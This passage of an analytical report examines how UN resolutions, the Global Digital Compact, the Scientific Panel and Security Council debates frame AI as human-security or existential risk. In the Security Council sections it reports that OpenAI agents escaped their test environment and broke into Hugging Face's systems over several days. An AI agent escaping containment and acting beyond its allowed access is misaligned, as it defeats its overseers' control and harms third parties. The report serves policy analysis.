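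States singled out people in vulnerable situations, asked governments to consider disability, gender and race in their policies, and mentioned workers in the poorest countries. They did not mention children, whom the Advisory Body used six months later as its main example of a group needing protection.

The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, used stronger language than the resolution when she introduced it. She said that AI "poses existential, universal challenges", as quoted in SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. The word "existential" does not appear in the resolution. Her next sentence was about deepfakes in political debate, so she seems to have meant "very serious" rather than a threat of extinction.

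China led the second resolution, 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), by China's state news agency Xinhua, reported four rounds of consultations and more than 140 co-sponsors.

The July resolution repeats, almost word for word, the phrase about "improper or malicious" design and use from the American text of March. It says only that these "could pose potential risks and challenges", without listing consequences as the March text did. The danger it describes at length is exclusion. It says that digital divides are widening and that developing countries struggle to keep pace and need help "so that they will not be further left behind". States also noted with concern that actions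 inconsistent with international law could hinder AI development. The clause names nobody, but it may refer to trade restrictions on AI technology.

The Assembly's remedies were therefore training courses, joint laboratories, technology transfer, and a report from the Secretary-General on the difficulties that developing countries face. It listed more groups of people than in March, including women and girls, persons with disabilities, Indigenous Peoples, children and youth, and people living in poverty or in remote areas, but it described them as facing barriers to enjoying the benefits of AI. It framed AI almost entirely as a development issue and, apart from a line on racism and algorithmic bias, said little about protecting these groups from AI.

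The two resolutions started from different coalitions, according to Michal Natorski of Maastricht University in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). European and other developed countries, with a few from Africa and Asia, initially sponsored the American draft, while developing countries from Africa, Asia and the Middle East sponsored the Chinese one. Each text then gained a "Group of Friends", an informal club of supporting states. The United States and Morocco led one with about 70 members, and China and Zambia led the other with about 80. The camps overlapped, since Zambia had also been among the first sponsors of the American draft.

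### The Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact

In September 2024, heads of state and government meeting in New York agreed on 56 actions, published in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024). The General Assembly adopted the draft, submitted by its President, without a vote as resolution 79/1. But Russia, Iran, North Korea and Syria were among the countries that backed a last-minute amendment on non-intervention in national affairs, which failed, according to UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024).

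The Pact's opening has the strongest language in any of the four resolutions. Leaders wrote of "rising catastrophic and existential risks", many caused by human choices, but did not specify the risks there. In the chapter on peace and security they named one, a nuclear war that "could pose an existential threat to humanity".

AI comes up in the introduction to the chapter on science and technology. Leaders wrote that such technologies are "dramatically changing our world", and the risks they named were wider divides, the gender gap, discrimination and inequality. Governments can read the opening sentence with or without AI as an existential risk, which probably made it easier to agree on.

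The Pact also ranks dangers, which neither Paris's critics nor the Scientific Panel did. Leaders called poverty "the greatest global challenge" a page after mentioning existential risks. China's resolution has nearly the same phrase. If delegations took this ranking literally, AI would matter first for its effect on poverty.

Two passages in the Pact come close to the idea of human security without using the term, though neither is about AI. Leaders promised "freedom from fear and freedom from want for all", and in the action on the causes of conflict they referred to challenges to people's "survival, livelihood and dignity".

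The Compact, an annex to the Pact, is the part that deals most directly with AI. Sweden and Zambia ran the talks. Their first draft, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), referred to "new risks for humanity, some of which are yet unknown". It described specific harms more fully for digital technology in general: sexual violence and child abuse online, hate speech, disinformation, lost jobs, and computing's energy use and waste. It listed women and girls, children, older people and people with disabilities as groups needing attention. Its proposed remedies for AI were a scientific panel, an annual dialogue, common standards, capacity-building and a fund.

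### The resolution that created the Panel

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, put the first two of those proposals into effect. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks, the President of the General Assembly submitted the draft, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025.

It names almost no harms. The Panel is to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, and the Assembly left the content of all three to the experts. The Global Dialogue has seven themes:

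- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- gaps in capacity;
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications;
- compatibility among governance approaches;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open models.

The Dialogue's overall purpose is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. The Assembly singled out only developing countries for help. The resolution does not name women, children or workers as people whom AI might harm, perhaps because it is mainly about procedure.

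Loss of control could come up under the first theme or under human oversight, but the Assembly excluded military uses of AI from the work of both bodies.

### Which words the Assembly used

The table shows whether each term occurs in the official texts. The entries for 78/265 come from the draft that the Assembly adopted. The Pact's column covers its opening through Action 29, which includes the chapters on development and on peace and security. The Compact's column covers the first draft of April 2024.

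| Term | 78/265 | 78/311 | Pact, to Action 29 | Compact, first draft | 79/325 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human security | No | No | No | No | No |
| Existential | No | No | Yes, of risks in general and of nuclear war | No | No |
| Catastrophic | No | No | Yes, of risks in general | No | No |
| Loss of control | No | No | No | No | No |
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital divide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
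| Sustainable development | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last three terms also survived into the adopted Compact, where they appear in the titles of its objectives.

The table somewhat understates concern for human security. It shows the language of rights and development as more prominent than that of either human security or existential risk, but most of the harms in the American resolution, such as discrimination, lost privacy and threats to jobs, are human security concerns that are not labelled as such.

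Making the same allowance for existential risk changes little, because the three numbered resolutions lack the idea as well as the word. None of them describes a harm humanity could not recover from or a system people could not stop. The closest phrases are "compound threats" and "human oversight", and both have more ordinary readings.

The agenda item under which a text is filed probably explains part of this. The United States and China both submitted their drafts under an item on following up economic and social conferences. A resolution filed there has to show what AI means for the Sustainable Development Goals, so it presents the harms as obstacles to reaching them. Resolution 78/265 lists progress on the goals first among the things that badly made AI threatens.

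### What negotiators added, softened and dropped

The surviving drafts of the Compact and of resolution 79/325 show some of the bargaining, but not which governments asked for each change.

The terms "existential", "catastrophic" and "loss of control" do not appear in the Compact's first draft or in the second, third or fourth revisions of resolution 79/325. These drafts therefore show no sign that anyone proposed an explicit warning about extinction and others struck it out, and the text that negotiators did remove was more practical.

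Under the April 2024 draft of the Compact, the Panel would report every six months and, where necessary, "provide early warning". Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, would take part in the annual dialogue. The final resolution of August 2025 requires only one report a year, allows thematic briefs, and mentions neither early warning nor safety institutes. The Panel can still use a brief to report a new danger between annual reports, but it has no instruction to do so.

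The Compact's objective on AI also changed, from a promise to "govern" emerging technologies for humanity to one to "enhance international governance" of them. The co-facilitators made this change in May 2024, as Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) pointed out. The new wording implies that governance already exists, in national capitals and elsewhere, and that the UN's role is to improve it. The proposed fund of 100 million dollars became a request for voluntary financing options, as the excerpt in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* shows.

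Negotiations on resolution 79/325 started from a draft that Spain and Costa Rica released in March 2025, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) by CADE, a project that follows digital diplomacy. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reproduced part of the draft in its comments (ICC, 2025). In that part, the Panel was to assess the "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" of AI and to identify "model biases". Both "capabilities" and "model biases" later disappeared. This gave both framings less support in the text, because assessments of frontier AI usually start with capabilities, and model bias is a central human security concern. The Panel still covered both subjects in its 2026 report, which suggests that the shorter wording did not restrict it much.

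The theme of capacity-building expanded the most. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), this theme of the Dialogue was two words, "capacity gaps". In the third, it was 41 words and specified high-performance computing for developing countries. Open-source software also became a separate theme in the third revision, while the theme on safe AI kept the same few words throughout.

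Negotiators also argued over what the Dialogue should lead to. The planned outcome changed with nearly every draft:

- a chapter on AI governance in a later review of the Compact, in the second revision;
- a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance before that review, in the third;
- a negotiated declaration that companies and others could endorse, in the fourth;
- consultations to agree on "common understandings", in the adopted text.

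Delegations received the fourth revision under silence procedure, and the co-facilitators had called it final. The Assembly adopted a different text about six weeks later, so at least one state had evidently objected. Negotiators replaced the declaration and restored a clause, missing from the fourth revision, that gives "due consideration" to experts whom governments nominate.

States also tightened some rules. The Assembly required candidates for the Panel to disclose conflicts of interest, which they had at first only been encouraged to do. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes an earlier plan in which a committee of 20, half of them elected and half appointed by the Secretary-General, would have chosen the members. In the end, the Secretary-General proposed 40 names and the Assembly made the final decision.

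### The vote on the Panel's members

The Secretary-General's list of 40 experts came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). When the list reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 members have no recorded position.

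The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), she wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia nominated, citing possible conflicts of interest and links to a state-owned bank. Several other speakers regretted that there had been a vote at all.

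The American objection was new in form. In March 2024, under a different administration, the United States had led the first AI resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States let the resolution creating the Panel pass without a vote in August 2025. On the same day, it forced a vote on another resolution, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it.

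The United States questioned whether the UN should be doing the work, and Ukraine questioned one appointment. Neither disputed which dangers are real. The vote therefore indicates how much political support the Panel has, but it provides very little evidence of whether governments prioritize human security or existential risk.

### An inevitable new age?

Natorski looks more broadly at how governments write jointly about AI. In texts from the UN, the G7, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and several other forums, he finds three recurring ideas: that AI opens a new epoch, which makes past solutions seem inadequate; that it is coming whatever anyone does; and that it always brings both opportunities and risks. He argues that together these ideas justify new rules and institutions, because doing nothing would leave states facing the consequences of AI with no influence over them.

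The pairing of opportunity and risk appears in all four resolutions, including in the Panel's instructions, which refer to "opportunities, risks and impacts". The sense of a new epoch is less consistent. Leaders expressed it plainly in the Pact, and the Compact's first draft begins with technologies "dramatically transforming our world". The two resolutions of early 2024 refer only to "rapid" change and acceleration, and 79/325 contains almost no such language.

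The resolutions mostly imply that AI's advance is inevitable. States worried about how poorer countries could keep up with the pace of AI, and did not ask whether developers should slow down. After the vote in February 2026, Spain's ambassador stated the idea openly, quoting his prime minister as saying that AI "may be unstoppable, but it cannot be ungovernable". But the call in resolution 78/265 to stop using systems that violate human rights is an exception, since it makes sense only if states think they can refuse some kinds of AI.

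Natorski chose his quotations to illustrate the three ideas and did not count how often they occur, so a few poor fits do not refute him. The more serious limitation for the question of framing is that his third idea treats all risks alike. A biased hiring tool and the end of humanity would both count as the "risk" in the pair, so his scheme cannot explain why the words in the upper half of the table are nearly always missing.

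One of his own examples narrows the possible explanations. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 28 participants, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. Four months later the United States brought the Assembly a text without that warning, and China did the same in July. Since both had endorsed the declaration, neither could have objected to the word "catastrophic" in itself. The British government had called the Bletchley meeting specifically to discuss the most advanced models, whereas the Assembly took up AI as a question of development. Most of the Assembly's 193 member states had not been at Bletchley, and many were asking for computers, training and a say in the rules.

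## How AI is discussed as a matter of peace, war and weapons

The General Assembly's resolutions on civilian AI never call AI an existential danger. Secretary-General Guterres has done so in public, and experts addressing the Security Council have disagreed about whether the danger exists. Diplomats discuss AI in war and weapons separately, in the Council, the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and a weapons convention in Geneva. A speaker there who warns of a threat to humanity may mean either a nuclear war that AI helps to start or an AI system that nobody can stop, two dangers with different causes and remedies.

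### What Guterres has called existential

On 12 June 2023, Guterres told reporters that the loudest warnings about generative AI came from the people who had built it, that they had compared the danger to nuclear war, and that the world should take them seriously. He relayed the comparison without endorsing it. Two weeks earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Guterres was launching a policy brief on lies and hatred online, and he added that generative AI must not distract people from the damage digital technology was already doing. He also said he was open to an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea his own Advisory Body set aside the following year.

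At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, UN Secretary-General António Guterres described runaway climate change and the runaway development of AI without guardrails as serious, even existential, threats that governments seemed powerless to act together against. His examples of AI's effects were closer to human security. He cited an International Monetary Fund warning that AI would probably worsen inequality, and he criticised technology companies for disregarding privacy and human rights.

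In September 2026, six days before world leaders gathered in New York, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats". He spent nearly half of his remarks on AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to exchange information and agree on common guardrails. Otherwise, he warned, a race to the bottom could one day lead to "a gigantic disaster at global level", as quoted in Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

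Inequality does not fit the strict definition of an existential risk, since even extreme inequality would not normally end humanity or permanently destroy its future. Guterres seems to use "existential" for whatever he considers gravest. "Runaway" is also ambiguous, because at Davos he used it for the development of AI, which governments were failing to govern, but a reader in 2026 could take it to mean AI systems that escape control. His remarks about a race to the bottom suggest that he still had the Davos meaning at least partly in mind.

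Guterres's last address to the Assembly, on 22 September 2026, fits this reading. Moyo (2026), in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*, reported that he saw the lack of accountability and oversight, not the technology itself, as the main threat, and that he called the new power of data, computing and algorithms "highly-concentrated". Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, listed the speech's other main subjects as wars, climate change and the reform of UN institutions.

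His language about AI became stronger between 2023 and 2026, but whenever he mentioned extinction, he also mentioned harms that people already suffer. He warned only in June 2023 that one might distract from the other.

### The Security Council's meetings from 2023 to 2025

A different member presides over the Security Council each month and usually chooses a subject for a showcase meeting. AI has mostly come up at these meetings. The president also strongly influences which experts speak, so the choice of speakers at any one meeting reflects one government more than the Council.

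The United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Members also held informal meetings, including one partly on hate speech that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised in December 2023.

The British meeting was titled "opportunities and risks for international peace and security", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*. Two experts spoke along with Guterres. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued that governments could not leave the development of AI to companies alone, because people could misuse the systems and the systems themselves could behave unpredictably. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the meeting, the Council's first on AI, that the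 technology carried a risk of human extinction because people had found no way to stop it from exploiting their weaknesses. Guterres discussed a wider range of risks, including terrorism, disinformation and the combination of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology.

Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, chaired the December 2024 meeting, where his government's two outside experts spoke. One of them, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024), he argued that current systems did not understand the physical world, had no persistent memory and could not really reason or plan. He expected future systems to match and surpass human intelligence, so he was denying only a present danger. His argument has since weakened, because by the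 summer of 2026 AI agents had carried out a break-in that lasted several days, which takes planning. The other expert, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, proposed a multilateral institute for AI research.

Guterres told the same meeting that humanity's fate should never be left to an algorithm's "black box". He was talking about targeting and nuclear weapons, not about AI taking over. He then discussed deepfakes that could set off diplomatic crises, data centres' use of energy and water, and a world of AI "haves and have-nots", which he expected to be permanently unstable.

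South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate on 24 September 2025, in which states from outside the Council could also speak. The experts were Yoshua Bengio, who later became co-chair of the Scientific Panel, and Yejin Choi of Stanford. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, Bengio said that AI might surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to design systems that always follow instructions. He listed loss of control, malicious use and concentrated power as risks. Choi spoke about access, saying that she wanted smaller models that need less data and that leading systems performed worse in many languages other than English.

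Governments brought up mostly present harms:

- Pakistan's defence minister said that its conflict with India in May 2025 was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another.
- Slovenia's president called Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine "testing grounds" for military technology.
- Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18 percent of the world's people and 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data, and refused to let the continent become a "lab rat".
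- Somalia's president warned of digital colonialism.

The US representative dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" together with "climate catastrophism" and a fixation on social equity, treating both the existential risk and human security framings as obstacles to progress.

In the UN press officers' summary, the speakers' view was that the misuse or weaponisation of AI could "pose an existential threat to humanity". The existential danger here comes from people using AI as a weapon, whereas Bengio is concerned about a system that people cannot control, even if nobody weaponises it.

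The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, found the range of subjects so wide that it asked which aspects of AI were the Council's business. Its analysts reported that states disagreed about this, and that Russia thought the Council's work on AI duplicated talks elsewhere. Slovenia suggested that the Council receive regular briefings. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a statement on AI that Slovenia issued on the last day of 2025 with the support of France, Denmark and Greece. A statement by the Council as a whole would have needed the agreement of all fifteen members.

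### The two meetings in autumn 2026

France used its presidency of the Security Council in September 2026 to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, reports France's argument that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, and such expertise can serve as a weapon. That argument concerns misuse, which fits the Council's idea of a threat, but much of the discussion that followed was about AI acting on its own.

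A series of incidents had made that concern less abstract. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. As the Assembly opened, the Scientific Panel described the case in a thematic brief on AI agents, a subject not on its July list.

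Bengio told the ambassadors that the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can monitor them and keep them safe.

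Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that was the victim of the incident, drew a different lesson. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that he thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest. He also warned against letting science-fiction imagery drive decisions. His account of the incident did not centre on a runaway machine, and he proposed disclosure and open-source tools as remedies. All four speakers still wanted some common system for reporting incidents or making them public, which would be useful whichever of them is right.

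France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the Security Council meeting and urged states to write rules together within the UN (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, in Chinese). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause.

Two months later, on 24 November 2026, the Council returned to war and diplomacy with an open debate, held under Latvia's presidency, on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres named three risks, which Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) describes in some detail. He said AI was shaping decisions about whom to kill, it was spreading falsehoods that make peace harder to agree on, and it had set off an uncontrolled race that also consumes energy, water and minerals. He mentioned common baselines for frontier AI and a wider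 framework for managing its risks, but loss of control was not one of the three risks he named.

Other speakers used similar words for different things. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026) reported this call alongside his objections to technological barriers and to interference in other states' affairs. India asked for human oversight of AI in armed conflict, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026).

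### What the Council decided

The Security Council adopted no resolution or presidential statement at its AI meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and press accounts of its two meetings in autumn 2026 describe speeches but no decision. The closest thing it has to a new institution is an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues' coverage of the November debate, *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

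AI does come up in the Security Council under older subjects, such as terrorism. The Council already knows how to handle threats like an armed group that uses drones and a chatbot. In September 2026 members prepared a presidential statement on terrorism, their first in five years, after reportedly tense talks over wording on new technology, according to the page of Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) on the anniversary of the 2001 attacks.

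An AI system that escapes control is harder to fit within the Security Council's mandate. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council must determine that a threat to peace exists before it can act. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* argues that the Council has barely worked out what this would mean for AI. The Council also lacks regular access to technical experts and struggles to establish who is responsible when private companies and opaque software are involved. The centre considers a new Council body on AI unrealistic for now because the permanent members would not agree to one.

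The main obstacle to Security Council action on AI is probably political rather than legal. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although it involved no armed attack. The Council could say the same about an AI system spreading through the world's networks. But AI, unlike Ebola, comes from the leading industry of a country that holds a veto, and that country could block the declaration.

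### Two meanings of human control

Nearly every speaker can now accept the phrase "human control", partly because it has two meanings. In talks on weapons it means that a person decides about the use of force, while in talks on frontier AI it means that people can stop or correct a system that acts against their instructions.

Humans can lose control over the use of force without losing control of an AI, and vice versa. Suppose an army lets software choose and strike targets with no person reviewing each one, and the software works as intended. The army has given up control over the use of force, but it still controls the AI because it can switch the system off. By contrast, the agents that broke into Hugging Face carried no weapons but acted outside the limits their developer had set.

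The danger of using AI in nuclear command is easy to confuse with the danger of AI that resists correction, because both could threaten humanity's survival. Guterres describes the danger of a government connecting AI to the systems that detect attacks and transmit orders. The software might then report an attack that is not happening, or leave a president three minutes to decide instead of ten. Even quite simple AI could put humanity at risk this way, because the threat comes from the warheads. Any nuclear-armed government can reduce this danger without a scientific breakthrough, by keeping people in charge of the decision. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments cannot make a comparable promise that AI will not resist correction, because developers do not yet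 know how to guarantee it.

The table separates the two kinds of claim at the five meetings.

| Meeting | On weapons and nuclear command | On AI escaping control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Guterres alarmed by AI combined with nuclear weapons | Zeng warned of extinction, Clark of unpredictable systems |
| December 2024 | Guterres wanted AI kept away from nuclear weapons at all costs | LeCun denied that current AI posed an existential risk |
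| September 2025 | Guterres said humans must decide on nuclear use; many states raised autonomous weapons | Bengio warned of it; the US rejected talk of existential risk |
| September 2026 | Speakers raised biological weapons and cyberattacks | The main subject, for Bengio and Amodei above all |
| November 2026 | Guterres called AI in nuclear command "a recipe for catastrophe" | A line in China's statement; common baselines for frontier AI in Guterres's |

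Claims about weapons came up at every meeting, usually from the Secretary-General or governments. Claims about AI escaping human control came almost entirely from scientists and company executives invited by the Council's president, so whether the Council discusses the subject depends on who holds the presidency.

### The landmine model

The movement against autonomous weapons belongs to the human security tradition. Non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. The campaigners object mainly to machines that work as designed, although the phrase "killer robots" suggests machines in revolt. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It acts on sensor data and a general profile of a target, so the person who activated it may not know whom it will strike, or when.

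A landmine works in much the same way, with a cruder sensor. Several founders of the campaign had worked on the ban on antipersonnel mines, including Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for it. Until the 1990s, governments mostly discussed mines in terms of their military usefulness. Campaigners shifted the discussion to farmers and children who lost their legs years after a war had ended. The treaty that states signed in Ottawa in December 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, and commits its members to clearing minefields and helping survivors. Lloyd Axworthy, then Canada's foreign minister, promoted the treaty as human security in practice. The Human Security Network, which later helped to bring the concept to the General Assembly, grew out of the same group of governments.

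The Convention on Cluster Munitions followed in 2008. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs, many of which fail to explode at first and kill people later. The convention defines victims to include the families and communities of those killed or injured, and requires states to assist them.

Campaigners can also learn from how both treaties were negotiated. Governments first tried to deal with mines and cluster munitions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. When that failed to produce a ban, willing states negotiated the two treaties elsewhere. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, but supporters argue that the stigma attached to these weapons still changed what many armies were prepared to use.

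The comparison with the landmine ban has limits. Mines had injured many thousands of people before the ban, and survivors could speak to diplomats. The campaign against autonomous weapons began before armies used them widely, so it had to argue from probable future harm, as people worried about existential risk also do. Checking compliance would be harder too. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but a software change can allow a drone that needed a person's approval to attack without it. The mine treaty has also become a somewhat weaker model since 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia.

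The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has proposed banning only those autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would limit where and when armies may use the others, and against what targets. In October 2023 its president joined Guterres in asking states to agree on binding rules by 2026.

### Assembly resolutions on weapons and military AI

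The General Assembly addresses autonomous weapons and military AI in two separate series of resolutions. Austria has led on autonomous weapons. Resolution 78/241, adopted in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Resolution 79/62 passed by 166 to 3 a year later and led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a yearbook chapter from a Stockholm research institute, note that this expanded the talks from Geneva to New York. Every UN member could take part there, including those that never joined the Geneva convention. More than 150 states supported another resolution in late 2025. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had voted for the 2023 text.

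The Netherlands and South Korea started the General Assembly's series of resolutions on military AI. Resolution 79/239, which passed by 159 votes to 2 on 24 December 2024, affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to use, and asked for a report on states' views. The resolution covers more than weapons. Software that analyses intercepted calls and recommends people to bomb is not an autonomous weapon if an officer approves each strike, but it is military AI, and an officer who has only a few seconds for each name may give the recommendation little scrutiny. A follow-up in 2025, resolution 80/58, set up informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026.

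Late in 2025 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. Well over a hundred states voted for it, and the United States and Russia were among those that voted against. The resolution deals with a danger that could be existential, but it won far fewer votes than the resolutions about protecting people from autonomous weapons, probably because it asks nuclear-armed states and their allies to change their behaviour.

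### What states agreed in Geneva in November 2026

Binding rules were supposed to come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013. From 2024 a group of government experts worked on possible elements of an agreement, though its mandate did not specify the agreement's legal form. The group reported to a conference of the treaty's members in November 2026.

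On 21 November the conference agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Global Issues reported that around 100 countries had pushed unsuccessfully for negotiations on a legally binding instrument. It also carried an article calling the outcome a "dead end".

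Experts may now write rules rather than only discuss what they might contain, which seems to be a small step forward. But any member can block the text, and two of the states with the most advanced military technology do not want to be bound by it. Guterres's 2026 deadline for a binding instrument has passed without one. Three days after the agreement, he again asked the Security Council for urgent negotiations.

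The states that want a treaty could leave the current talks, as the landmine campaigners did, and negotiate one either in the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, or at a conference of their own. They would get stronger rules sooner, but those rules would not bind the armies whose weapons worry them most. The two-year term gives these states a reason to wait, though waiting will be harder to defend once it ends.

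### What the military exclusion hides

In resolution 79/325 the Assembly limited both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to the non-military domain. The American and Chinese resolutions it adopted in 2024 had the same limit. Military powers would probably not have accepted a consensus text that invited scientists to examine their programmes, and states already had other forums for discussing weapons. The separation of military from civilian AI was visible as early as September 2025. Klare (2025) observed in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that the Security Council discussed military AI one day and the Assembly's event to launch the Dialogue left it out the next.

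The exclusion clearly covers autonomous weapons, targeting software and AI in nuclear command. Its effects are less obvious in fields such as biology, where civilian and military uses share the same technology. The Panel can examine whether a public chatbot helps an amateur make a pathogen more dangerous, but a state weapons programme's use of the same model for the same purpose would be military and so excluded. The Panel's list of gaps in its evidence accordingly refers to chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors. Yet a state has laboratories, trained staff and money, and might benefit much more from such help than an amateur would.

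Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, whoever makes them. An international organisation inspects chemical plants, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state's use of AI to design a pathogen could therefore escape scrutiny by both the UN's scientists and its arms controllers.

Cyberattacks raise the same problem. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the Panel could describe the incident because a civilian company was testing the agents. If the agents had belonged to a military cyber unit, the incident would have been outside the Panel's mandate, even though the technical failure and the lesson for everyone else would have been the same. Armed forces are also less likely than companies to publish such failures, so the Panel probably undercounts cases of agents disobeying instructions.

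The exclusion of military AI limits what the Panel may study, but not whom its members may address. In September 2026, Bengio addressed the Security Council as the Panel's co-chair and spoke about civilian systems. The Council has no comparable source on AI in nuclear command, because the Panel may not assess it and the governments that know most about it keep that information secret.

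## What governments say, and how their positions differ

The Security Council has only fifteen members, but every UN member can speak in the General Assembly's general debate each September. In 2026, most of them talked about AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, counted 135 leaders who raised the subject during that year's high-level week, compared with three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

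The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, gave a different count. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), he told delegates that 128 of the 194 delegations had addressed AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. He said more delegations had spoken about AI than about climate change or human rights. The totals may differ because the high-level week includes meetings besides the general debate.

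A leader has about fifteen minutes at the podium, so even a short mention of AI takes time from another subject. The count of mentions is therefore decent evidence of attention to AI, but not of how leaders frame it, because a president who promises AI tutors for village schools adds as much to the total as one who warns of machines that nobody can stop. The UN's own account of the debate, as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation, highlighted "control, accountability and equitable access", and a speech about any one of these could ignore the other two.

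The choice of starting year also makes the rise look steeper. September 2022 was the last general debate before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the count for almost any later year would look like a large increase. The 2026 debate opened two months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Without figures for the years between, nobody can tell from these counts whether leaders were responding to chatbots, to the break-in or to each other.

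### The United Kingdom

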